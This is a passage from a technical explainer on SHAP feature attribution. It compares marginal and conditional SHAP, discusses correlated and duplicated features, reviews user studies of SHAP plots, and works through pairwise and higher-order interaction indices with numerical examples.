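Under the marginal value function, the expected output at the point (1, 0) is −1 when only x₁ = 1 is known, because x₂ is 0 half the time, giving an output of 1, and 1 or −1 the other half, giving −3. The expected output is 0 when only x₂ = 0 is known, and the output is 1 when both are known. Adding x₁ first therefore lowers the expected output by 1, and adding it second raises it by 1. These average to a SHAP value of zero for x₁, so x₂ receives the entire attribution.

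The point (−1, 0) is the mirror image, and at the other two points both SHAP values are zero. The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 0 for x₁ and ½ for x₂. An analyst who followed this ranking would discard x₁, which equals the output, and keep x₂, which is unnecessary.

The problem comes from the output of −3, which the model gives only at points such as (1, 1) that never occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore consider every combination of values that the features take separately, a set they call the extended support. They prove that the model's output on this set is independent of a feature if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the set.

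For two features, the proof takes a few lines. Let a(x₁) be the expected output when only x₁ is known, b(x₂) the expected output when only x₂ is known, and m the average prediction. The SHAP value of x₁ is

½ [ a(x₁) − m + f(x₁, x₂) − b(x₂) ]

If this is zero for every combination, then f(x₁, x₂) = b(x₂) + m − a(x₁). Averaging both sides over x₂ with x₁ fixed gives a(x₁) on the left and a constant minus a(x₁) on the right. So a(x₁) must be the same for every x₁, and f depends on x₂ alone. The averaging step requires the equation to hold for each x₁ combined with every value of x₂, so zeros on the observed rows are not enough.

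In practice, the remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. In the four-point example, this raises the mean absolute SHAP of x₁ from 0 to ½. A guarantee also holds for values that are small but not zero. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's mean absolute SHAP on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, some function of the other features approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar result, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular method for approximating SHAP values.

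This guarantee is weak for models with many features. With 20 features, the bound is 400ε, so guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires a mean absolute SHAP of at most 0.000025. The error is also averaged over shuffled rows, and only a small part of them may be realistic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their ring example with an optimisation program, so it proves that the ordinary ranking can fail but doesn't show that failure is common. They also say that better methods exist for eliminating features.

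Shuffling cannot find redundant features either, because it destroys the dependence that lets one feature replace another. In the four-point example, x₂ still has a value of ½ after shuffling, although x₁ alone reproduces every prediction on the real data. Citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, Sarpong and Commey warn more generally that the Shapley axioms do not by themselves make a score suitable for selecting features.

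### How data scientists read the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine an income model. Five used SHAP and six used a tool for plotting additive models. The researchers had planted six common problems in the data, including two columns that both recorded education. Such duplication can split the importance between the columns and make each look minor. Only three of the 11 participants noticed the duplication. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

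A follow-up survey of 197 people used the same two tools. Only 1.9% accurately described what the score axis of the global importance plot measured, and 48% did not understand it at all. These figures combine both tools, but SHAP users were less accurate than users of the other tool on questions about reading the plots. About half of the participants saw plots with rearranged labels that made the least important features appear most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants did but considered it just as ready for deployment.

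Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, then ran a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners. Each answered five multiple-choice questions about a dataset and a model, including which feature they would remove if they had to. People with SHAP plots answered 42.4% of the questions correctly and took 4.6 minutes, compared with 59.2% and 19.7 minutes for people without ready-made explanations. People with plots of an additive model did about as badly as those with SHAP plots, and people with interactive tools did no better.

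The problem therefore seems to be how people use ready-made plots more than SHAP itself. The comparison group also had hints and could write its own code to compute feature importance, so the experiment does not show that SHAP values are missing the needed information.

Published research contains misreadings too. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business studies and quotes advice to choose features with a positive mean SHAP value because they have positive effects on the outcome. But in a linear model, a feature's mean SHAP value is zero whether its coefficient is positive or negative, so it cannot indicate the direction of an effect.

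Showing people more than one ranking may make them more careful. Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers who all used the standard ranking in their work. Seven returned to examine a model, first with that ranking and then with all four. Summary and dependence plots were available from the start, but participants began to doubt their first answers only when they saw the rankings disagree. Five of the seven used or suggested using the disagreements to investigate the model, though several worried that this would take too long in practice. In the first interviews, developers had also asked for ways to explore correlated features and measure the combined influence of related ones, which none of the four rankings provides.

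### Global questions that pooled values can answer

Pooled SHAP values are most useful for questions about one feature at a time in one trained model:

| Question | What to look at | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the feature's share of a prediction, on average? | mean absolute SHAP | applies to this model, population and value function |
| Does it matter for many people or only a few? | summary plot, typical range, frequency in the top three | same as above |
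| Does the model contain interactions? | vertical spread in the dependence plots | marginal value function |
| How does the prediction change with the feature? | dependence plot | the model is close to additive |
| Can other features reproduce the output without it? | mean absolute SHAP after shuffling the columns | a value very near zero means yes, but a larger one does not mean no |

Explaining a model's accuracy requires a different game, in which v(S) measures the model's error instead of its output. Lundberg and colleagues did this for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The mistake was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of the error credited to one of the rooms changed visibly at that point. Such values show which features help or harm the existing model's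 accuracy, but not how accurate a new model would be if trained without one of the features.

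## How statistical dependence between features changes SHAP values

Columns in real tables are usually correlated, so choosing the marginal or the conditional value function can greatly change the SHAP values for a given model and row. We call the results "marginal SHAP" and "conditional SHAP".

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, but because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal one, which amounts to assuming that features are independent (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*). Recent versions of TreeSHAP, the standard software for tree ensembles, use the marginal function by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

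### Two correlated features in a linear model

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α, and the model is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. As in any linear model, marginal SHAP uses each feature's own coefficient, so it attributes β₁x₁ to x₁ and β₂x₂ to x₂ for any α.

With the conditional function, knowing x₁ also changes what we expect of x₂, from 0 to αx₁. Knowing x₁ alone is therefore worth β₁x₁ + αβ₂x₁, and knowing x₂ alone is worth β₂x₂ + αβ₁x₂. Averaging over the two orders gives the formulas in the residuals paper by Kumar and colleagues:

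φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (α/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ − (α/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

One feature gains exactly what the other loses, and the amount is proportional to the correlation. For the model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), the conditional values are 1 + α and 3 − α:

| Correlation | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 and 3.5 |
| 0 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
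| 0.9 | 1 and 3 | 1.9 and 2.1 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, but raising x₂ by one unit still changes the prediction three times as much as raising x₁ by one unit. Conditional SHAP values therefore do not show how the prediction would change if someone changed an input.

Conditional SHAP values can also be nonzero for a feature at its average value. At the input (1, 0), the marginal SHAP value of x₂ is 0. But if we already know that x₁ is 1, we expect x₂ to be α, so learning that it is 0 lowers the expected prediction by 3α. Learning x₂ first doesn't change the expected prediction. The conditional SHAP value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, −1.5α.

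A reader cannot recover the correlation from either column of the table. The marginal values are the same in every row. The conditional values change, but 1.5 and 2.5 are also the SHAP values of the model 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ with independent features.

### Adding a copy of a feature

Kumar and colleagues (2020) show that conditional SHAP values depend on how many redundant columns the analyst includes. Suppose that for some row, knowing feature A raises the expected prediction by 4, knowing B raises it by 6, and knowing both raises it by 8. A adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 3. B adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 5.

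Now we add a column C that is an exact copy of B. Under the conditional function, knowing C is the same as knowing B, so C alone is worth 6, B and C together are still worth 6, and any coalition that contains A and at least one of the copies is worth 8. There are six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 0 |
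| B, C, A | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

B no longer ranks above A, although the model's prediction is unchanged for every real row. With a second copy of B, A would rank first with 2.5, and each version of B would get 1.83. Adding the values of B and its copies does not recover B's original value of 5, because the total is 5.33 with one copy and 5.5 with two.

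Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking column that matches it perfectly, two auditors of the same function will get different SHAP values if only one of them counts C as a feature.

With marginal SHAP, a copy that the model ignores gets a value of zero and leaves the other values unchanged. But if training splits B's weight between B and its copy C, so that 3x_B becomes 1.5x_B + 1.5x_C, B's marginal SHAP value halves even though the predictions on real rows stay the same. Marginal SHAP therefore depends on which of several equivalent functions training produced, whereas conditional SHAP depends on which columns the analyst includes.

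Exact copies are rare, but weaker correlation has a similar effect. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index zero credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some credit when the researchers included it among the features, and the other features became relatively less important.

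### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In their simplest example, the model's output is just x₁, and x₂ is a second binary feature that always equals x₁. For a row where both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each feature ¼, while marginal SHAP gives ½ to x₁ and nothing to x₂.

The argument for the marginal value function is causal. A model's inputs cause its output, and we can set one input without changing the rest, even though the real attributes they represent may influence one another in unknown ways. To find the effect of setting some inputs, we should therefore leave the others with their usual joint distribution, as the marginal value function does. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was correct, and researchers who replaced it with better estimates of the conditional function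 made SHAP worse.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which marginal SHAP came much closer than conditional SHAP to the true contributions. However, they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional SHAP departs from that definition, but they don't test whether the definition is right.

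Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's particular model, so the explanation should be "true to the model". They trained a logistic regression on data from a peer-to-peer lending site to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

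This result was also close to guaranteed. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) note in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* that the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. In a linear function, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change in the function's output from setting that feature to its mean.

A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares less about any particular model, so the explanation should be "true to the data". Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 of them, chosen at random, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear method that tends to pick only a few features from each correlated group. When the genes were ranked by mean absolute SHAP value, conditional SHAP recovered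 more of the 40 than marginal SHAP did, because it also credits genes that the Lasso left out.

Marginal SHAP worked about as well as conditional SHAP when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear method that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating conditional SHAP values took six hours.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger case for the conditional function. Correlated data occupy only part of the space of possible inputs, and two models with different formulas can give the same outputs throughout that part. Conditional SHAP gives both models the same explanation because it evaluates them only there. Marginal SHAP also evaluates them elsewhere, so its explanations can differ, and someone can exploit this to hide a model's bias.

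Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income from the Adult census data, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the average marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero. The conditional SHAP values for the two networks remained similar.

Janzing and colleagues could reply that the zero is correct, since changing the sex column no longer changes the output. The new network presumably infers sex from other columns, such as marital status. Conditional SHAP is useful here because it reveals that association, but it would also give sex a nonzero value in a model that used a correlated column for a legitimate reason. A nonzero value is therefore a reason for an auditor to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model discriminates.

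Frye and colleagues also link conditional SHAP to predictive power. If a model outputs the true probability of a label, its expected output given some features is the best possible prediction from those features alone. They tested this with ten yes-or-no features about drug use, training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They used each forest's accuracy as the value of its subset. The resulting Shapley values agreed with a single forest's conditional Shapley values for the correct label, averaged over the data. This comes closer to showing whether retraining could make up for the loss of a feature, but it requires a nearly ideal model and still gives only one number per feature.

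The two sides disagree about what an explanation should hold constant. Michiels and colleagues illustrate this with a risk score that equals x₁, which is correlated with x₂. If a court uses the score, x₁ might be an earlier offence and x₂ the defendant's race. The explanation should then give race no credit, to show that the score does not use it. In a hospital, x₁ might be a high heart rate and x₂ obesity. A patient might want obesity to get some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the score. But this reasoning holds only if obesity causes the high heart rate. Conditional SHAP would give obesity the same credit if a third factor caused both conditions and losing weight did not help.

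### Predictions for impossible inputs

The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it tests the model on rows that could never occur. To explain a pregnant woman's prediction, it treats her sex as unknown and fills it in from the whole population, which creates rows describing pregnant men. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) uses this example against permutation importance, a related method that shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error grows.

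Such rows matter because training does not control a flexible model's predictions on them. Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had equal weights, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. It ranked the features correctly when the first two were independent, and when the model was linear, because a linear model applies the same formula outside the data.

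In a simpler simulation, the target was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but highly correlated with x₁. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, its trees averaged training points from distant regions, so the predictions also changed with x₂. Shuffling x₂ moved many rows into those corners, which made x₂ look important.

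Marginal SHAP also mixes values from different rows. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which x₃ is always the product of x₁ and x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are known and x₃ is not, marginal SHAP fills in values for x₃ that almost never equal the product. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) lists SHAP among the methods with this problem and gives retired children as another example of what shuffling can create.

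Frye and colleagues measured how often marginal SHAP gives wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, and a model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation should give those five features the five largest SHAP values. Marginal SHAP failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more. It failed because it combined readings of 0 from one point with readings of 1 from another, which created new outliers. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

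But Frye and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they knew the conditional distributions exactly. In practice, an analyst has to estimate how the unknown features are distributed for every possible set of known ones. These estimates come from additional models, which have their own errors, and *Semiparametric Inference* notes that existing software provides no confidence intervals proven to be reliable for the resulting importance scores.

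Some researchers have therefore looked for a compromise. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, criticize conditional SHAP for depending too much on the input distribution. Their method still sets inputs but evaluates the model only where real data lie. *RelShap* (2026) deals with tables in which one column determines another. It follows this dependency only from the determining column to the derived one, so in a linear model half of the derived column's credit moves to the column that determines it. These methods change how SHAP divides credit but still produce one number per feature.

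### When correlation and interaction cancel out

Correlation between features does not affect marginal SHAP values in a linear model, but it can in other models. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, consider the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1. If their correlation is 0.3, the product x₁x₂ averages 0.3, so the average prediction is 0.6.

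At the input (1, −0.7), the prediction is −1.1. The expected output is 1 given only x₁ and −0.7 given only x₂. Adding x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.6 to 1, while adding it after x₂ lowers the expected output from −0.7 to −1.1. The SHAP value of x₁ is the average of these two changes, 0.4 and −0.4, which is zero.

For any row, the marginal SHAP value of x₁ is

φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂ − correlation

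If the features were independent, x₁ would have a SHAP value of 0.3 in this row. The correlation lowers it to zero by raising the average prediction that SHAP compares the row with. A reader could not tell from the zero that it combines an effect of x₁ alone, an interaction and a correlation in the data. Conditional SHAP gives x₁ a nonzero value, about 0.41 if the features are normally distributed, but that value also combines all three.

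Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge that plotting the SHAP values for all rows would show that x₁ matters, but the value for this row would still be misleading. They conclude that when features are correlated, a local explanation is meaningful only if it lists the interactions separately.

### Redundancy and synergy in malware data

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) examines both value functions in malware detection. Malware detectors often use hundreds of measurements from a Windows program file, such as how often each byte occurs, which text strings the file contains and which system functions it imports. These measurements are dependent because they all describe the same file. For example, compressing a program changes many of them at once.

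The researchers prove that if a model uses one feature and the table contains m equivalent versions of it, conditional SHAP gives each version 1/m of the credit. They also prove that if a model uses only feature B, the conditional SHAP value of an unused feature R is

½ × (expected output given R − average output)

This value can change sign when the same detector runs on a different collection of files, because R may occur with high outputs in one collection and low outputs in another.

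They then measured the relations between groups of features in three public datasets:

| Dataset | Measure | Main finding | Version of SHAP it undermines, according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER-2018 | mean absolute correlation | redundancy among byte counts, strings and byte entropy | conditional |
| BODMAS | mean absolute correlation | the same, but stronger | conditional |
| EMBER-2024 | interaction information | synergy among headers, imports, data directories and digital signatures | marginal |

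Interaction information is the information two feature groups give about the prediction together, minus the sum of what each gives alone. It is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy, and the largest values in EMBER-2024 were about 0.20 bits. Mohseni and colleagues argue that redundancy makes conditional SHAP spread credit over features the model does not use, and that synergy is a problem for marginal SHAP because replacing one group's values with those from another file destroys a combination the model depends on.

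The contrast between the datasets is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers used different measures. Correlation between features cannot detect synergy, so EMBER-2018 and BODMAS may contain synergy too. Synergy also does not necessarily cause marginal SHAP to produce unrealistic rows. In the toy model, fever and cough are synergistic but independent, so mixing values from different patients creates no impossible combinations. Marginal SHAP produces unrealistic rows whenever features are dependent, as the redundant features in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS are.

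Mohseni and colleagues also added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018. When they gave each of 20 features one copy, the original features lost 49.5% of their credit in a LightGBM model (a tree ensemble), close to the predicted half. With up to 100 copies, the loss stayed at 40–50%, although the 1/m rule predicts about 99% for 100 copies. In XGBoost, another tree ensemble, the loss varied widely, with a median of 29%, and some features gained credit.

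The study describes the detectors as fixed, but it explains these results by how each program selects among identical columns when building its trees. This suggests the researchers retrained the models with the copies. If so, much of the credit probably moved because the new trees used the copies, and marginal SHAP values would move in the same way. The experiment shows that redundant columns can make SHAP values unstable, but it is weak evidence about conditional SHAP.

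### Splitting a SHAP value into two parts

Michiels and colleagues propose to report the effects of the model and of the dependence separately. When a feature joins a coalition under the conditional function, two things happen. The feature takes its actual value, and our expectations about the features that are still unknown change. The method computes these steps one after the other:

- The interventional part is the change in expected output when the feature takes its value but the unknown features keep the distribution they had before.
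- The dependent part is the further change when the distribution of the unknown features is updated.

Averaged over all orders, the two parts add up to the conditional SHAP value. For x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.5, they are:

| Feature | Interventional part | Dependent part | Conditional SHAP | Marginal SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 |

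Half of the credit for x₁ comes from what it reveals about x₂. The interventional part compares a feature's value with the value expected given the known features, which is not always the overall mean, so it differs from marginal SHAP. It is still zero for any feature that the model ignores, so race in the court example would have only a dependent part.

The split can reveal dependence that other summaries miss. Michiels and colleagues apply it to x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with normally distributed features. At a correlation of 0.5, each feature adds 1.5 to the expected output whether it comes first or second. The conditional SHAP values are therefore 1.5 each and the Shapley residuals are zero, as they are for the additive model 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ with independent features. Because the effects of the interaction and the correlation cancel, every conditional coalition value, measured from the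 average prediction, is also the same in both cases. But the dependent part is 0.75 per feature in the correlated case and zero in the independent one.

Like conditional SHAP, the method is difficult to apply in practice because it needs estimates of the conditional distributions. Michiels and colleagues assumed normal distributions, or a simple extension of them, for their real datasets. They acknowledge that they judged the results mostly by theory and their own intuition.

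The dependent part varies with how much the model uses the other features, so it does not measure how strongly two features are related. It also does not identify which of the other features is responsible. If a model's output is x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the dependent part of x₁ is zero, because learning x₁ changes our expectations only about x₂, which the model ignores. Marginal and conditional SHAP do not report dependence as a separate quantity, so an analyst has to measure it in the data.

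## Interaction: what pairwise and higher-order scores add

An analyst can measure dependence without looking at the model, but measuring interaction means comparing the model's outputs for different coalitions. Most methods start from the second-order difference of two features i and j:

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The pairwise interaction between features i and j is what i adds when j is already known, minus what i adds when j is unknown. Swapping i and j gives the same number.

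For the patient with both symptoms in the first fever-and-cough model, the difference is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. In the additive model that gives 40 points for each symptom, it is 80 − 60 − 60 + 40 = 0, even though both models had the same SHAP ranking. The functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ also had the same SHAP values at (1, 1, 1), but the difference for x₂ and x₃ is 0 in the first and 2 in the second, whether or not x₁ is known.

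With the marginal value function, two features that the model never combines have a difference of zero for every coalition. With the conditional value function, the difference can be nonzero. In the additive model x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), with a correlation of 0.5, the value is 2.5 for x₁ alone, 3.5 for x₂ alone and 4 for both. The difference is −2, which comes entirely from the dependence between the features. The examples below therefore use the marginal value function.

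### SHAP interaction values

When there are more than two features, the difference can change with S, so a single score for a pair has to be some kind of average. The Shapley interaction index, which Owen proposed for pairs in 1972 and Grabisch and Roubens extended to larger groups in 1999, treats i and j as one player who arrives in a random order with the others. The score is the average difference, given the features that arrived before the pair:

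Iᵢⱼ = Σ ( s! (d − s − 2)! / (d − 1)! ) × Δᵢⱼ(S)

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i and j, and s is the size of S.

Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values split this score equally between the two features. Whatever remains of a feature's SHAP value is its main effect:

main effect of i = φᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The main effects and pair scores together add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. For fever in the first fever-and-cough model, the split is:

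| Patient | SHAP value of fever | Main effect of fever | Half of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Fever only | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Cough only | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| Neither | −10 | −20 | 10 |

The main effect now depends only on whether the patient has a fever. The vertical spread in the dependence plot came from the interaction, which has its own column here.

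The interaction is positive for two kinds of patient and negative for the other two, so its average over the population is zero. Analysts who want a global ranking of pairs therefore average the absolute values. This average loses the pattern across rows. The method of Ittner and colleagues keeps that pattern by comparing whole columns of interaction values.

### Where the contributions of larger groups go

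Suppose three features together contribute 60 points, but only when all three are known. An explanation limited to single features and pairs has no term for their joint effect, and the available indices assign the 60 points to single features and pairs in different ways.

The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 30 points, because the third feature arrives before the pair in half of all orders. The three pairs then have 90 points between them, more than there were to share. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object to this inflation and to its effect on the main effects. In SHAP interaction values, each feature's main effect becomes 20 − ½(30 + 30) = −10, although no feature does anything alone. Their own example adds a three-way term worth c to three features that contribute 1 each. The main effects are then 1 − c/6, which is negative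 when c is above 6. (The paper gives 1 − c/3, but with that figure the parts don't add up to the output.)

The index can also be zero when features interact. In a majority vote among three people, the second-order difference for two of them is 1 if the third has not voted yes and −1 if the third has. The two values average to zero for every pair, even though nobody can pass a motion alone.

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose the Shapley-Taylor index instead. When the index includes no interactions larger than pairs, each single feature gets only what it adds to the empty coalition. Each pair gets its second-order difference given the features that arrive before both of its members, averaged over random orders in which all features arrive separately. The 60 points go to the last two of the three features to arrive, so each pair gets 20 on average and each single feature gets 0. In the majority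 vote, each pair gets ⅓.

SHAP values are also a least-squares fit. They approximate each coalition's worth by adding up one number per member, with no error allowed for the empty and full coalitions. Over the other coalitions, they minimise a weighted sum of squared errors, with the largest weights on very small and very large coalitions. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) generalises this fit by adding a number for every pair, or for every group up to a chosen size, and fitting all the numbers together. In the three-feature example, it gives −10 to each feature and 30 to each pair. The approximation is then −10 for one known feature and 10 for two, although the true worth is 0 in both cases. For all three features it is 60, which is exact.

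The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg score groups of up to n features. At n = 1 they are ordinary SHAP values, and at n = 2 they are SHAP interaction values. Raising n by one adds scores for the next larger groups and corrects the scores of smaller groups so that the total still matches the prediction. Groups of exactly n features always get their Shapley interaction index. When n equals d, the total number of features, every group has its own score, so no group's effect has to be reassigned to other groups.

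The table compares the indices when they stop at pairs and 60 points belong jointly to three or four features:

| Index | Three features: each pair | Three features: each single | Four features: each pair | Four features: each single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 30 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | 30 | −10 | 20 | −15 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 30 | −10 | 18 | −12 |

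Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley-Taylor because its scores for single features leave out most coalitions. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 units through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone achieves nothing, and each pair +0.1, which wrongly suggests that people work better together. If the loss per pair is 0.2, the full team produces nothing and every Shapley-Taylor score is zero.

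Shapley-Taylor's 0 is still correct in a narrower sense, because one person alone produces nothing. The choice of index matters only when the model contains interactions among more features than the explanation allows. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has no interactions among more than n features, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n all recover the model's own terms.

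### Splitting the whole function

An explanation with a separate term for every group avoids the problem of where to put the larger interactions. A functional decomposition writes the model as a constant, main effects, pair terms and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The same function can be split into main effects and interactions in many ways. For example, x₁x₂ is a pure pair term, but it also equals (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) + x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has main effects. Choosing a value function determines the split. The constant is then the average prediction, and the other terms are the contributions of single features, pairs and larger groups. SHAP values divide each of these contributions equally among the features in the group. The pair term fᵢⱼ is the second-order difference for the empty coalition.

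Hiabu and colleagues apply this to x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.3, where the SHAP value of x₁ was zero at (1, −0.7). The decomposition gives x₁ a main effect of x₁ − 0.6, which is 0.4 in this row. The pair term is 2x₁x₂ + 0.6, or −0.8, and half of it, −0.4, cancels the main effect. The decomposition shows the two parts separately, although the correlation still affects both through the 0.6.

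Each term depends only on the values of its own features, so the full set is both a global and a local explanation. In a model of bike rentals, for example, the term for hour and working day has the same value at 8 a.m. on every working day, whatever the weather, so an analyst can plot it once for the whole model. The values of all the terms for one row add up to that row's prediction. A SHAP value combines the terms, so it can change with any feature in the row.

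Bordt and von Luxburg show the difference with a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts income from ten features. When they plotted ordinary SHAP values for age, the points were widely scattered. The scatter shrank as they allowed interactions among more features, and when they allowed interactions among all ten (n = 10), the points lay on a single curve.

Hiabu and colleagues decomposed a tree ensemble trained on bike rentals. Whether it was a working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour, with more rentals on working days in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. A three-way term showed that hour and temperature had a stronger combined effect on non-working days, which pairwise scores could not show separately.

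An analyst can also use the decomposition to remove a feature without retraining, by deleting every term that contains it. In a simulation by Hiabu and colleagues, men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Salary was one unit per hour, plus 20 units for being male. The full model predicted a median gap of 29.79 units between men and women. Retraining without sex left the gap at 29.79, because the model used working hours in its place. Deleting the terms that contained sex reduced the gap to 10.57. Treating the remaining gap as legitimate assumes that the difference in hours is fair, which the decomposition cannot establish.

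With d features there can be 2ᵈ terms, and a plot of a four-way interaction is hard to read. Hiabu and colleagues compute the terms exactly for ensembles of shallow trees, where each tree uses only a few features. If one tree uses two features and another uses three others, they need 10 averages instead of 31. The full calculation is infeasible for a large neural network without such a structure. Like marginal SHAP values, the terms can also differ between two models that make the same predictions on every realistic row.

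### The H-statistic

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed a global measure for a pair of features in 2008. It uses partial dependence, the model's average output when we fix one or two features and let the others vary as they do in the data. This is the same average that the marginal value function uses. The H-statistic measures how much of the variance of a pair's joint partial dependence is left after subtracting the partial dependence of each feature alone. In terms of the decomposition, it is

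H² = average of fᵢⱼ² / average of (fᵢ + fⱼ + fᵢⱼ)²

where the averages run over the data and each part has first been shifted to average zero.

An additive model has an H² of 0 for every pair, while the product of two independent features that average zero has an H² of 1. In the first fever-and-cough model, the pair term is always 20 or −20, so its average square is 400. The joint partial dependence is 60 points above its average for one patient in four and 20 below it for the rest, so its average squared deviation is 1,200 and H² is 400/1,200, or ⅓.

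The H-statistic squares its terms, so positive and negative interactions cannot cancel. But H² measures interaction as a share of the pair's joint effect, so it can be close to 1 for a pair that hardly affects the predictions. This may explain why it did poorly on some models in a test by Oh, which used functions of eight features with known interactions. Averaged local scores ranked the true pairs first in every scenario. The H-statistic did equally well for the true functions and random forests, but only 54% of its top-ranked pairs were correct for XGBoost and 15% for a neural network.

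### Substitution or blocking

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) write in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that many users treat a positive pair score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. Oh shows why this is unsafe with two functions of two bits, OR and AND, where all four inputs are equally common. OR outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1, and AND outputs 1 only if both are.

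| | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | ¾ | ¼ |
| First bit known | 1 | ½ |
| Second bit known | 1 | 0 |
| Both known | 1 | 0 |
| Pair score | −¼ | −¼ |
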